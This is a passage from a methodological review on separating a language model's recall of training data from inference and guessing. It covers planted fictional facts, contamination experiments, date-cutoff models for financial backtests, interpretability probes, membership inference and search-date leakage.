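Planted events differ from foils in that some of the models have read about them. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 short premises. They used a year and some random words to vary the premises, and avoided science fiction themes such as time travel. GPT-4o expanded each premise into an outline of people, places, dates and causes, and then into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in total. One asks where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place (answer: Lake Ypsilon).

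To find guessable questions, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question with the document and again without it, then grade its own answers. They dropped the questions it got right without the document, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036. This check probably missed some guessable questions, because the prompt told GPT-4o to reply that the answer was unknown if it did not know, so it may have declined questions it could have guessed.

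For the training experiments, the researchers turned these questions into multiple choice and further trained Llama and Gemma models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training text was 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on documents about only two thirds of the events. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions about | Number | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
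|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Held-out events | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

If the model had improved by storing facts, its score should have risen mainly on the events it had read about. The gains differ by only 0.5 points, and the published counts imply a standard error of about 1.7 points, so recall of individual facts may account for a few points of the gain or none. A tester who had looked only at the first row would have attributed all 13 points to recall. The invented documents did cause the improvement, since training on web text alone produced none. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model learned mostly general patterns in the documents.

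One held-out question shows what such a pattern might be. The question is who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model chose "tie" before training and the correct answer, "Thomas Bright", afterwards. It had seen nothing about the phenomenon, but a model can answer correctly by learning that a "who" question needs a person's name.

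The researchers report several such difficulties. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions because they took the wrong options from the answers to other questions. Some questions had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity". GPT-4o wrote many duplicate questions despite efforts to vary the premises, and the events may overlap more than intended. The researchers have since released a version with wrong options written by GPT-5 mini and checked using several attempts to answer with and without the documents. The results above come from the older questions.

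They also found that the form of the planted text matters. Training on the outlines, which list the facts plainly, improved the answers least, even though the models nearly memorized them. Training on the varied documents worked better. If a tester plants a fact only as a list entry and the model cannot answer a question about it, the tester has learned little about how models store facts from ordinary text.

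### Plausible futures and altered facts

Another approach is to train a model on an altered version of a real fact, for example that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue against this because the change contradicts so much else the model has learned. If the United Kingdom is in Oceania, a question about which countries might win the European football championship has no clear answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on altered facts whose subject and original answer often appear together on Wikipedia. The model then answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly, and they attribute this low accuracy to the contradictions.

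Their alternative, ParallelEvents, consists of 41 networks of linked facts about invented events between 2030 and 2035, such as elections, tournaments, typhoons and economic crises. They gave language models the structure of real events from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had them generate new events of the same kind. People then checked the results and edited about 35% of the entries. The facts have to be consistent with each other. For example, a typhoon's wind speed has to match its severity, and no two disasters can strike the same place at the same time. Only 0.39% of the altered or added facts link a subject and an answer that appear together in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles, compared with 38% in MQuAKE-CF, an older set of altered facts.

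The argument is sound, since a model that fails after a contradictory edit may have learned the new fact but been unable to reconcile it with the old ones. The 17.86% is weaker support than it looks, because there is no matching figure for plausible events planted in the same way. Future dates cause another problem, because a model may decline to answer questions about them. When Zheng and colleagues supplied the ParallelEvents facts through the prompt, using several existing methods, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17.09%, mostly because it declined 72.53% of the questions. A comparison of twin models should therefore require both to answer every question. The tester should also leave out details that are already public, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament, because the untrained twin may know them.

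ParallelEvents helps separate recall from inference because some of its questions ask for a single planted fact, while others require combining a chain of about three facts on average. A model that recalls each fact but fails on the chain has stored the facts but cannot combine them.

### Planted test questions at known doses

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model must read a fact to remember it, which tests with invented events do not show. The researchers planted real test questions with their answers in the training data, along with book passages, biographies and chat logs. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each model has a twin trained in the same way without the planted texts. The researchers randomly chose whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so frequently repeated items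 should be no easier than the others on average. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched planted items, to keep the counts accurate.

Zhang and Stadie compared the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens with its twin and calculated how much higher it scored on the planted test questions. In the last row, they subtracted the difference between the two models' scores on questions that neither had seen.

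| Copies in the training data | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.022 | −0.010 | +0.053 | +0.186 | +0.358 | +0.381 |
| After subtracting the difference at 0 copies | 0 | +0.011 | +0.075 | +0.207 | +0.380 | +0.403 |

Accuracy rose by 1 percentage point with one copy and by 40 points with 256 copies. Most of the increase came between 4 and 64 copies. The gain from one copy is smaller than the 2-point difference between the twins on unseen questions, so it is not good evidence that a single copy helped. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) also notes that the Hubble twins sometimes give different answers to questions that neither saw in training. Wei and colleagues found gains from a single copy on three test sets, but their models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so one copy was a larger share of the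 text.

Whether a model remembers a fact also depends on when it saw the fact during training. In experiments with the smaller model, items planted only in the first quarter of training left no detectable memory at the end, while items planted only in the last quarter left more memory than the same items spread throughout training. A model may therefore answer as if it had never seen a fact, even when the developer's records show that it was trained on it.

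The wording of the test can also hide what a model has stored. Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, in training data and then asked them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Planting more copies could lower the score. Models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, failed to answer the originals. With biographies, however, models that had read paraphrased versions could supply details when asked in new wordings. When there were many copies, the larger model trained on paraphrases did this better from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. A tester should plant each fact in several wordings and test it in others.

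In Hubble, training on some test questions rarely improved answers to the rest, whereas in FictionalQA the gains were almost as large on unseen events as on seen ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), three models trained on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, all improved on the other half too. Compared with a model trained without the questions, one gained 15.3 points on the seen half and 11.4 on the unseen half. The 15.3 points measure how much exposure inflated its score on the seen half, but only 3.9 of them, the difference between the two gains, are specific to the questions it was trained on. To separate this specific gain from the general one, a study needs both an otherwise identical model trained without the questions and some test questions that neither model saw.

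A twin model that never saw the data also gives the target score for data removal. Wei and colleagues tried three removal methods on passages and biographies planted 256 times. None of the methods reached the target, and all three also damaged the model's memory of similar items it was supposed to keep.

### Models with dated training data

A developer can also leave out all text from after a certain date, rather than a single fact. If no later text slipped into the training data, a model that correctly answers a question about a later event must have inferred the answer, followed a cue or guessed. Its accuracy therefore gives a floor for what a model can legitimately infer, and comparing it with a version that has a later cutoff shows how much reading about the period adds.

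He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, present ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with yearly training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks, they had the models complete a list of US presidents and sentences about six major events, such as the 2001 Enron scandal. No version gave a correct answer about anything after its cutoff. This is some evidence against leaks, but it is not conclusive, because the models also missed facts they should have known. For example, the version trained on data up to 2016 named Martin Luther King as the winner of that year's presidential election.

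He and colleagues then had ChronoGPT classify news headlines from 2007 to 2023 as good or bad for a company's shares, always using a version trained only on text from before the headline. Trading on its answers gave a Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with its variability, of 0.95. Two modern models whose training data covered much of the period scored 1.53 and 1.76. The researchers conclude that at least 54–62% of the modern models' apparent skill does not depend on leakage. They call this a lower bound because ChronoGPT is smaller and trained on much less text, which would lower its score even if there were no leakage in any model. But the percentage depends heavily on which modern model is used for comparison. Llama 3.2 1B, another modern model, scored only 0.38, lower than ChronoGPT, even though ChronoGPT had seen no later text.

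Comparing versions of the same model avoids much of this problem. Yan and colleagues did so with DatedGPT, whose versions have the same size and about the same amount of training text. They used 61,290 pairs of a company and a day's headlines from 2014 to 2024. For the leak-free signal, the version from the previous year classified each year's headlines, and for the leaky signal, the 2024 version classified them all. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 without leakage and 3.65 with it. They also fitted the equation

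$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 s^f_{i,t} + \beta_2\,(s^b_{i,t} - s^f_{i,t}) + \varepsilon_{i,t+1},$$

where $r_{i,t+1}$ is the next day's return on company $i$'s shares, and $s^f$ and $s^b$ are the leak-free and leaky signals (1 for good news, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad). The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ allow for differences between companies and days, and $\varepsilon$ is the part left unexplained. If $\beta_2$ is positive, the leaky signal predicts returns beyond what the leak-free signal does. A rise of one standard deviation in the difference between the signals went with a return 26.4 basis points higher, more than ten standard errors from zero.

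Some of that premium may not come from leakage. $\beta_2$ would also be positive for two leak-free models that make different mistakes when they classify headlines, because combining their classifications improves the prediction. Fitting the same equation to two leak-free versions, such as those from one and two years before each headline, would show how large this effect is. The rise in the Sharpe ratio isn't open to this objection, but the 2024 version also did slightly better than the older ones on general tests, which may explain part of the rise. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely explanation, partly because each version was trained from scratch on a similar amount of text.

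He and colleagues consider leakage modest in their own models because the latest version of ChronoGPT did not earn the most in every period. The two findings are compatible, since Yan and colleagues found no clear premium when they applied their test to ChronoGPT, and a weak model may have stored too few outcomes to benefit from them.

### How far a dated model can stand in for a current one

Much earlier cutoffs leave more history to test but less text to train on. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English texts dated 1700 to 1913. The paper compares it with Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, by asking both about historical events. An answer had to give the right year and some correct information not in the question. The best version of TypewriterLM met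 both requirements for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and Talkie-1930 did so for 34.5%.

Both models got almost nothing right about events after their cutoffs, though a few later facts had leaked into their training data. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running journals. The library had dated some volumes by the year the series began, so later issues passed the filter. They also cite a report that Talkie-1930 correctly names the US president in 1936. The name alone could have been a guess, because Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. DatedGPT avoids wrong publication dates by using the date when a program collected each web page. A page collected in 2015 may be decades old, but it cannot report events from 2016.

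A small model cannot show how much a frontier model could infer from text of the same period. It stores fewer of the schedules, trends and base rates that good guesses depend on, and it combines them less well. Subtracting a small model's score therefore corrects too little for guessing and overstates how much the frontier model has stored.

Recall also changes with size, since the larger Hubble models remembered items after fewer copies. An effect measured between two small dated models can't be assumed to hold for a large one. Measuring both the floor and the effect of exposure at several sizes is safer because it shows how they change, although frontier models are still far outside the range of sizes that researchers have tested.

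### Choosing a design

The choice depends mostly on whether the tester can train the model, see its output probabilities or only read its answers.

| What the tester has | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Take a floor from published dated models | The floor is too low for a stronger model |
| The model's output probabilities and a small budget | Steer it with two small models | It may only appear to have forgotten |
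| Open weights and a small budget | Train two copies further, each on half of a set of invented events | Further training may not resemble the original training |
| No training budget, but a need for known training data | Use the published Hubble twins | The models are small and the planted items are fixed |
| A budget for training small models from scratch | Train twins, with several pairs if possible | Results may not hold for larger models |
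| Control over a frontier model's training | Plant invented facts at random before training starts | Nobody can add the test afterwards |

Steering is the cheapest substitute for a missing twin of a large model. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train one small model on text to forget and another on text to keep. Each model gives every possible next token a score, and they adjust the large model's score $l_P$ to

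$$\hat{l} = l_P + \alpha\,(l_{\text{keep}} - l_{\text{forget}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scores 6 in the large model, 1 in the model trained on text to keep and 4 in the other ends up at 3. This made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model much less likely to name remembered takeover targets. The large model still contains the knowledge, however, and Merchant and Levy warn that the adjustment can fail when the small models expect a different answer format. A tester should check it against events the large model has never seen before treating the result as a floor.

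Training from scratch takes much more compute. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a processor for AI work, and the Hubble project used 200,000 hours. The extra compute is justified when a study needs a known record of what the model was exposed to. The design also works for forecasting questions with planted outcomes, and for studies that remove texts instead of adding them, as in models trained on filtered biology data.

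The developer of a frontier model can get much of the benefit without a second model. It can write several thousand invented facts, plant a random selection in the training data at different repetition counts and keep the rest out. The model's accuracy on the unplanted facts gives the guessing floor at full size, and its accuracy on the planted ones shows how recall rises with repetition. Hubble's planted texts made up 0.016% of the larger training set, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* uses planted test questions to estimate how much exposure has inflated a benchmark score. As with foils, the developer has to keep the unplanted facts unpublished.

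## Judging whether a single answer was remembered

Comparing trained and untrained models measures an average effect over many facts, but a tester sometimes has to judge one answer, such as a forecast that looks too good or a hazardous fact that the developer thought it had filtered out. Nobody can retrain a large model for every answer, so the tester must rely on indirect evidence.

The results for the whole test give a starting probability that a right answer was stored. In the earlier example, a model answered 68% of questions correctly with a guessing floor of 20%, which implied that it had stored 60% of the answers. A right answer picked at random therefore had a 0.60/0.68 = 88% chance of being stored. The chance that the model needed the training text to get it right was lower, at 0.48/0.68 = 71%, because it would have guessed some of the stored answers correctly anyway. With the same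 score and a floor of 50%, the two figures fall to 53% and 26%. Evidence about the particular answer should then raise or lower these estimates.

### Sorting answers by behavior

Saynova and colleagues sort completions with a method called PRISM, which has three tests. The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all, so "was born in" must lead to a place and not to a word like "the". The second is whether the answer is stable, which means it must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from".

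The third test uses three filters to detect cues. Two adapt Poerner and colleagues' name filters, which check whether the subject's name contains or suggests the answer. The last replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" to see whether the sentence frame alone suggests the answer. To count as recall, an answer must also be correct and concern a subject with a page-view score above 1,000, based on Wikipedia traffic in 2019. For clear examples of cue-based answers, the researchers used made-up names from an online generator. The table shows four completions by GPT-2 XL.

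| Completion | Rewordings with this answer | Page views | Cue found | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore | 7 | 1,418 | None | Recall |
| Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia (in fact Berlin) | 1 | 215 | Not tested | Guesswork |
| Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of Ukraine | 6 | 0 | Name | Shortcut |
| Balo Windhair has a citizenship of Canada | 5 | 0 | Sentence frame | Shortcut |

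The first row is uncertain because a stable answer with no detected cue can still be a guess. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so the model may have guessed from the name undetected. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some guesses. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 stable answers about made-up subjects that no filter flagged, compared with 8,352 that exactly one filter flagged. It linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, for example, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

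The researchers used the same tests to estimate that 510 of 1,209 supposedly known facts rested on shortcuts. The sentence frame suggested the answer in 335 cases, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. They classified 478 others as likely recall, but some of these may be lucky guesses. The dataset has only one wording per fact, so they could not test whether answers stayed the same across wordings. They built PRISM to collect clear examples of each type, not to classify every answer.

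### Internal signs of recall

If recall and guessing use different parts of a model, a tester could tell them apart by looking inside it. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, in which a researcher adds noise to the model's representation of the subject and then restores the original values in one place at a time. If restoring a place brings the answer back, the model relies on that place. For recall, GPT-2 XL relied most on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, which earlier studies had linked to stored facts. For guesses, it relied more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and for answers from cues, no single place was decisive. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject, the answer's probability fell by about 80% for recall and 40% for guesses.

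They then trained a small classifier to sort completions into recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text, using only the results of causal tracing. Its accuracy was 72% for GPT-2 XL and 78% and 74% for two Llama 2 models, where chance is 25%. This is too low to settle a single case, and it may overstate how well the classifier detects recall. All the recall examples are about well-known subjects, the guesses are about obscure ones, and the shortcuts are about made-up ones. The classifier could therefore do well by detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject, even if it can't tell whether the model recalled the fact.

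Later work makes that explanation more likely. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 factual prompts and divided the wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the subject of the prompt. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong but is using a strong association between Obama and Chicago. If it has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and answers that she was born in Portland, it is mostly making that up.

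Existing detectors distinguished correct answers from inventions well, with an AUC of 0.86–0.93 for Llama. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random pair of cases in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. For wrong answers based on an association, the AUC was only 0.48–0.69, because the model's internal activity looked much like that behind a correct answer. The same association would produce a right answer to a question about where Obama worked as a community organizer. Such internal signs can show that a model used what it had learned about a subject, but not that it had stored the specific fact. Cheang and colleagues also counted every correct answer as recalled, so their correct group probably includes some good guesses.

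The signs also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers, which carry information between words, mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A tester would have to work out the pattern for each model from answers already known to be remembered or inferred.

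Several papers from 2026 look for a general difference between reasoning and recall, with mixed results. They mostly use probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that a single weighted sum of those values separates reasoning prompts from factual ones as well as a full probe does, but limits this claim to its 400 examples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes told three kinds of reasoning apart perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed differences in format. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cautions that its knowledge and reasoning questions used different templates.

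*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that probes would start to work at an earlier layer for retrieval than for reasoning. The difference was 13.6% of the model's depth, but the researchers judged it fragile because it fell to 6.1% without two of the 22 results. These studies also compare types of task. A model can answer a factual question by inference, so a probe that recognizes factual questions doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer.

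There is little evidence for larger models. Cheang and colleagues and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* both used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot inspect the internals of closed frontier models.

### Asking for the memory directly

A tester can also ask for the outcome itself and leave everything else out of the prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, do this for share prices in the 2026 revision of their paper. One of their queries gives Llama 3.3 70B the name and ticker symbol of Eastman Kodak Company and the date July 29, 2020. It asks whether the closing price went "up or down compared to the previous trading day", and tells the model to use only what it recalls about that date. The model has to reply with one word: "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability of each word and calculate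 what they call the lookahead propensity:

$$L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

A value near 1 means the model predicts a direction, and a value near 0 means it replies "unknown". The model replied "up" to a July 28 headline reporting that Kodak's shares had tripled on a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day, the shares closed up another 318%. A model trained on reports of that second jump could rate the headline as good news because it remembers the jump.

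Gao and colleagues ran such queries for 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. $L$ was close to 0 for about 42% of them and at least 0.95 for about 23%. The yearly average of $L$ peaked at 0.88 in 2020. The model's training data end in December 2023, and all 7,806 values for 2024 were below 0.0001.

Memory would produce this collapse, but so could a model that recognizes 2024 as later than its cutoff and declines to answer, as GPT-4o seems to have done in LLMLagBench. $L$ measures how readily a model names a direction, so a confident guess looks the same as a memory. Checking whether the directions are right helps tell them apart. In the period before the cutoff, a certain "up" went with a return only 0.53 percentage points higher than a certain "down" did. The standard deviation of the returns was about 4.3 points. If returns were normally distributed, always remembering the right direction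 would make a difference of nearly 7 points, and a difference of 0.53 corresponds to being right about 54% of the time. This calculation is rough, and the regression behind it doesn't count remembering that the whole market rose that day. Even so, most of the confident answers were probably guesses.

A tester can learn more by including days when the market was closed, since a model that replies "up" for a Saturday must be guessing. Asking about ten trading days also helps, because guessing by coin toss would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

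*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) uses a similar query without the "unknown" option. GPT-4o had to state whether a currency had strengthened, weakened or stayed the same in a given month, and Izadyar formed a "pure hindsight portfolio" from the answers. The tested strategy's returns were unrelated to this portfolio's, which Izadyar takes as evidence that the model was reasoning. But forced answers mix memories with guesses. If most are guesses, the portfolio's returns would be unrelated to the strategy's even if a few strong memories had helped the strategy.

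A separate test is better suited to single inputs. Izadyar gave GPT-4o undated economic figures and asked what year they were published. When GPT-4o named a year, it was right 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.4% for picking one of the 29 years at random. A model that can't identify when a figure was published will have difficulty recalling what the currency did next.

Even if a model remembers an outcome, it may not use it. To test whether recall feeds the forecast, Gao and colleagues fit

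$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varphi s_{i,t} + \eta L_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(s_{i,t} \times L_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1},$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the model's rating of the headline, from −1 for bad to 1 for good. As in the DatedGPT equation, $r_{i,t+1}$ is the next day's return, and $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ allow for differences between companies and days, with $u$ as the remainder. If $\delta$ is positive, the ratings predict returns better where the model is readier to name the outcome. They found $\varphi = 0.141$ and $\delta = 0.162$, with $\delta$ more than three standard errors from zero. A one-step better rating therefore went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when $L$ was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. Allowing for the model's confidence in its rating hardly changed $\delta$.

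Memory or volatility could explain this, because $L$ was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. The same good news would go with larger gains on high-$L$ days even if the model remembered nothing. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ remove average differences between companies and days, but not differences in how strongly prices react to news. Letting the effect of $s$ vary with volatility would help separate the two explanations. For 2024, $\delta$ was not distinguishable from zero, but $L$ hardly varied that year, so the regression had almost no chance of detecting an effect. $\delta$ is also an average over thousands of headlines, so it does not show whether memory influenced the rating of any one of them.

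### Dating the claims in a rationale

If the model explains its forecast, a tester can check the explanation for information from after the date from which the model is supposed to forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits the explanation into single claims and finds the earliest date on which each was publicly known or could be worked out. A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the forecast date. Most dated claims require a web search. The method resolves vague dates conservatively, so "2023" becomes December 31, 2023.

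A leaked claim matters more if the forecast depends on it. The researchers therefore run the model again with different subsets of the claims and calculate each claim's Shapley value, its average effect on the forecast over every order in which the claims could be added. With $\phi_i$ as the Shapley value of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ equal to 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if not, the leaked share of the reasoning is

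$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

Suppose a model forecasts 50% with no claims, 60% with a legitimate claim A, 75% with a leaked claim B, and 95% with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. B adds 25 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its value is 30. The leaked claim's share of the 45-point increase is therefore 30/45, or 67%.

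The researchers tried the method on three models given only an instruction to respect the date. On 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs, the leaked share averaged 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 questions settled after the cutoffs, it was between 0.2% and 0.6%, which the researchers attribute to made-up claims that happened to have late dates. False alarms are rare, then, without web search. When the models could search the web with a date filter, the leaked share on the later questions rose to 17–18.5%, and the late information must have come from the search results. A leaked claim is therefore good evidence of recall only if the model had no other access to later information.

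A rationale without leaked claims is much weaker evidence, because the audit covers only what the model writes. A model that remembers which shares rose during the pandemic could rank them highly and justify this with facts from 2019, and every claim would pass. In the study of simulated ignorance by Li and colleagues, about 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the models did better on events they could remember.

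Zhang and colleagues' data fit this concern. When Qwen reviewed and corrected its own reasoning, the leaked share on the 1,942 questions fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its accuracy score only fell from 80.5 to 79.9. Either the leaked claims had contributed little, or the model still used what it remembered without writing it down. Shapley values can't show which explanation is right, because they divide up only the part of a forecast that changes with the claims. If the model would make the same forecast without any claims, the audit can't explain why.

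Reviewing the reasoning made more difference when the task was to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019. The leaked share fell from 26.0% to 10.3%, and the ranking score fell from 0.704 to 0.602, where 0.5 is chance. The remaining 0.1 above chance could come from skill or from memory that the model didn't write down.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

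Membership inference tries to establish whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as a news report of the outcome. Most methods measure how well the model predicts the text. One of the best known, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least expected words, because almost any model can predict "the" and "of". If $S$ contains the 20% of tokens that the model considered least likely, the average is

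$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \log P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1}),$$

where $w_n$ is the $n$th token. A higher value suggests that the model has seen the text. In the first version of their paper, Gao and colleagues used this score as their measure of recall, citing an AUC of 0.72 on a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. The revision replaced it with the date-only query.

Newer results support that decision. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Duan and colleagues which found that membership inference performs close to chance on the training data of large language models. One likely reason is that a model sees most texts only once or a few times among billions of others. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy of a test question in the larger training set had no clear effect on accuracy. Another reason is that a report the model never saw may share most of its sentences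 with one it did see.

The earlier successes of membership tests often came from differences in date. If the training texts in a benchmark are from 2021 and the unseen ones are from 2024, a program can separate them by looking for new names and recent years, without consulting the model. Roy and colleagues report that Das and colleagues found such blind methods beat the best membership tests on nine published datasets.

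Roy and colleagues ran into related problems, and the second version of their paper reverses the main conclusion of the first. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 42,800 prompts about share prices from 2019 to 2024. Their combined score perfectly separated dates before and after each model's cutoff, but only because it included the distance to the cutoff. They then compared models on the same date to test whether membership scores could identify those with that date in their training period. The AUC was initially as high as 0.99, but fell to between 0.487 and 0.537 once they put each model's scores on a common scale, so the original scores had mostly reflected which model produced them.

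That adjustment probably removed some real signal too. About 92% of the Qwen models' prompts were from before their cutoff, and about 86% of the GPT-2 models' were from after theirs, so rescaling each model around its own average hides much of any true difference between prompts from before and after a cutoff. A test within one model avoids this problem. For TinyLlama, the AUC was 0.93 over the whole period but only 0.72 within nine months of its cutoff and 0.38 within three. Gradual changes in financial text would produce this pattern, since they build up over years and have little effect over a few months. Training data also thin out just before a cutoff, which could explain some of the decline but not a result below chance.

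Even a perfect test of whether a report was in the training data would leave open whether the model remembered the answer. The model may have been trained on the report without retaining the outcome, or it may have learned the outcome from another report.

### One forecast taken through the checks

Llama 3.3 70B rated the headline about Kodak's loan as good news for the share price, with a confidence of 1.0. Its explanation was that the loan "boosts prospects".

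The tester should first reword the question and replace Kodak with an invented company. The headline reports a loan and a tripled share price, so the model would probably still rate the news as good. If it does, the rating is not recall in the counterfactual sense, because the headline was enough to produce it.

That leaves open whether the model also remembers the next day's rise. It answered "up" to the date-only query, but a guess has about an even chance of being right, so the correct answer at most doubles the odds that the model remembered the rise. A model that remembered only the loan could also have inferred the rise. Naming the 318% gain without being given the headline would be much stronger evidence of memory.

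The remaining checks add little. The explanation makes one claim, which the headline supports, so an audit would find no leak. But the prompt's limit of under 25 words left little room for a leak to appear. Llama's weights are public, so a tester could use causal tracing, but a loose association with Kodak might look the same as a stored fact. A membership score for the next day's news report would hardly change the odds. The model may well remember the rise, but it probably didn't need that memory to rate the headline as good. Memory could still have raised its confidence, so a cautious tester would leave this forecast out of a backtest.

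If several checks point to memory, how confident we can be depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds start even and three checks each favor memory by 3 to 1. If the checks are independent, the combined odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three respond to the same thing, they count as one check, and the probability is 75%. Many of the checks are affected by how well known the subject is. A well-known company gets more page views, and models give more stable answers about it and show stronger internal signs of familiarity. A model may also be more willing to say whether the company's shares rose or fell, even if it hasn't stored the outcome. Agreement among these checks is therefore little more evidence than one of them alone. The evidence for memory is stronger if the model gives an exact detail that nobody could have guessed and an older model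 given the same prompt does not.

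## Estimating how much memory inflates a forecasting score

A tester can drop one suspicious forecast from a backtest, but this does little if the model remembers hundreds of outcomes too faintly for checks on single answers to detect. The tester then needs to know how much those memories improved the overall score.

A developer comparing ten versions of a system wants results this week, which only a backtest can give, because waiting for the outcomes of new forecasts takes too long. A backtest is fair only if the outcomes have not reached the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through what the model receives when it forecasts, such as search results, from leakage through its training data. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data problem grows as new models are released, because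 a question about the future for last year's models falls within the training data of this year's.

### How outcomes get into a backtest

Forecasting systems often search the web, and in a backtest researchers restrict the search to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, then did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged how much each page revealed about the answer.

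| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the question opened | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing newer, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page would not catch every such case. For another question, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

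El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that leaked major clues or the answer. On these questions, clean pages hardly helped, and the apparent benefit of searching came from leaked information. Leaks would probably improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer and showed the model about five leaky pages on their own, whereas a real system would find them among dozens of clean ones.

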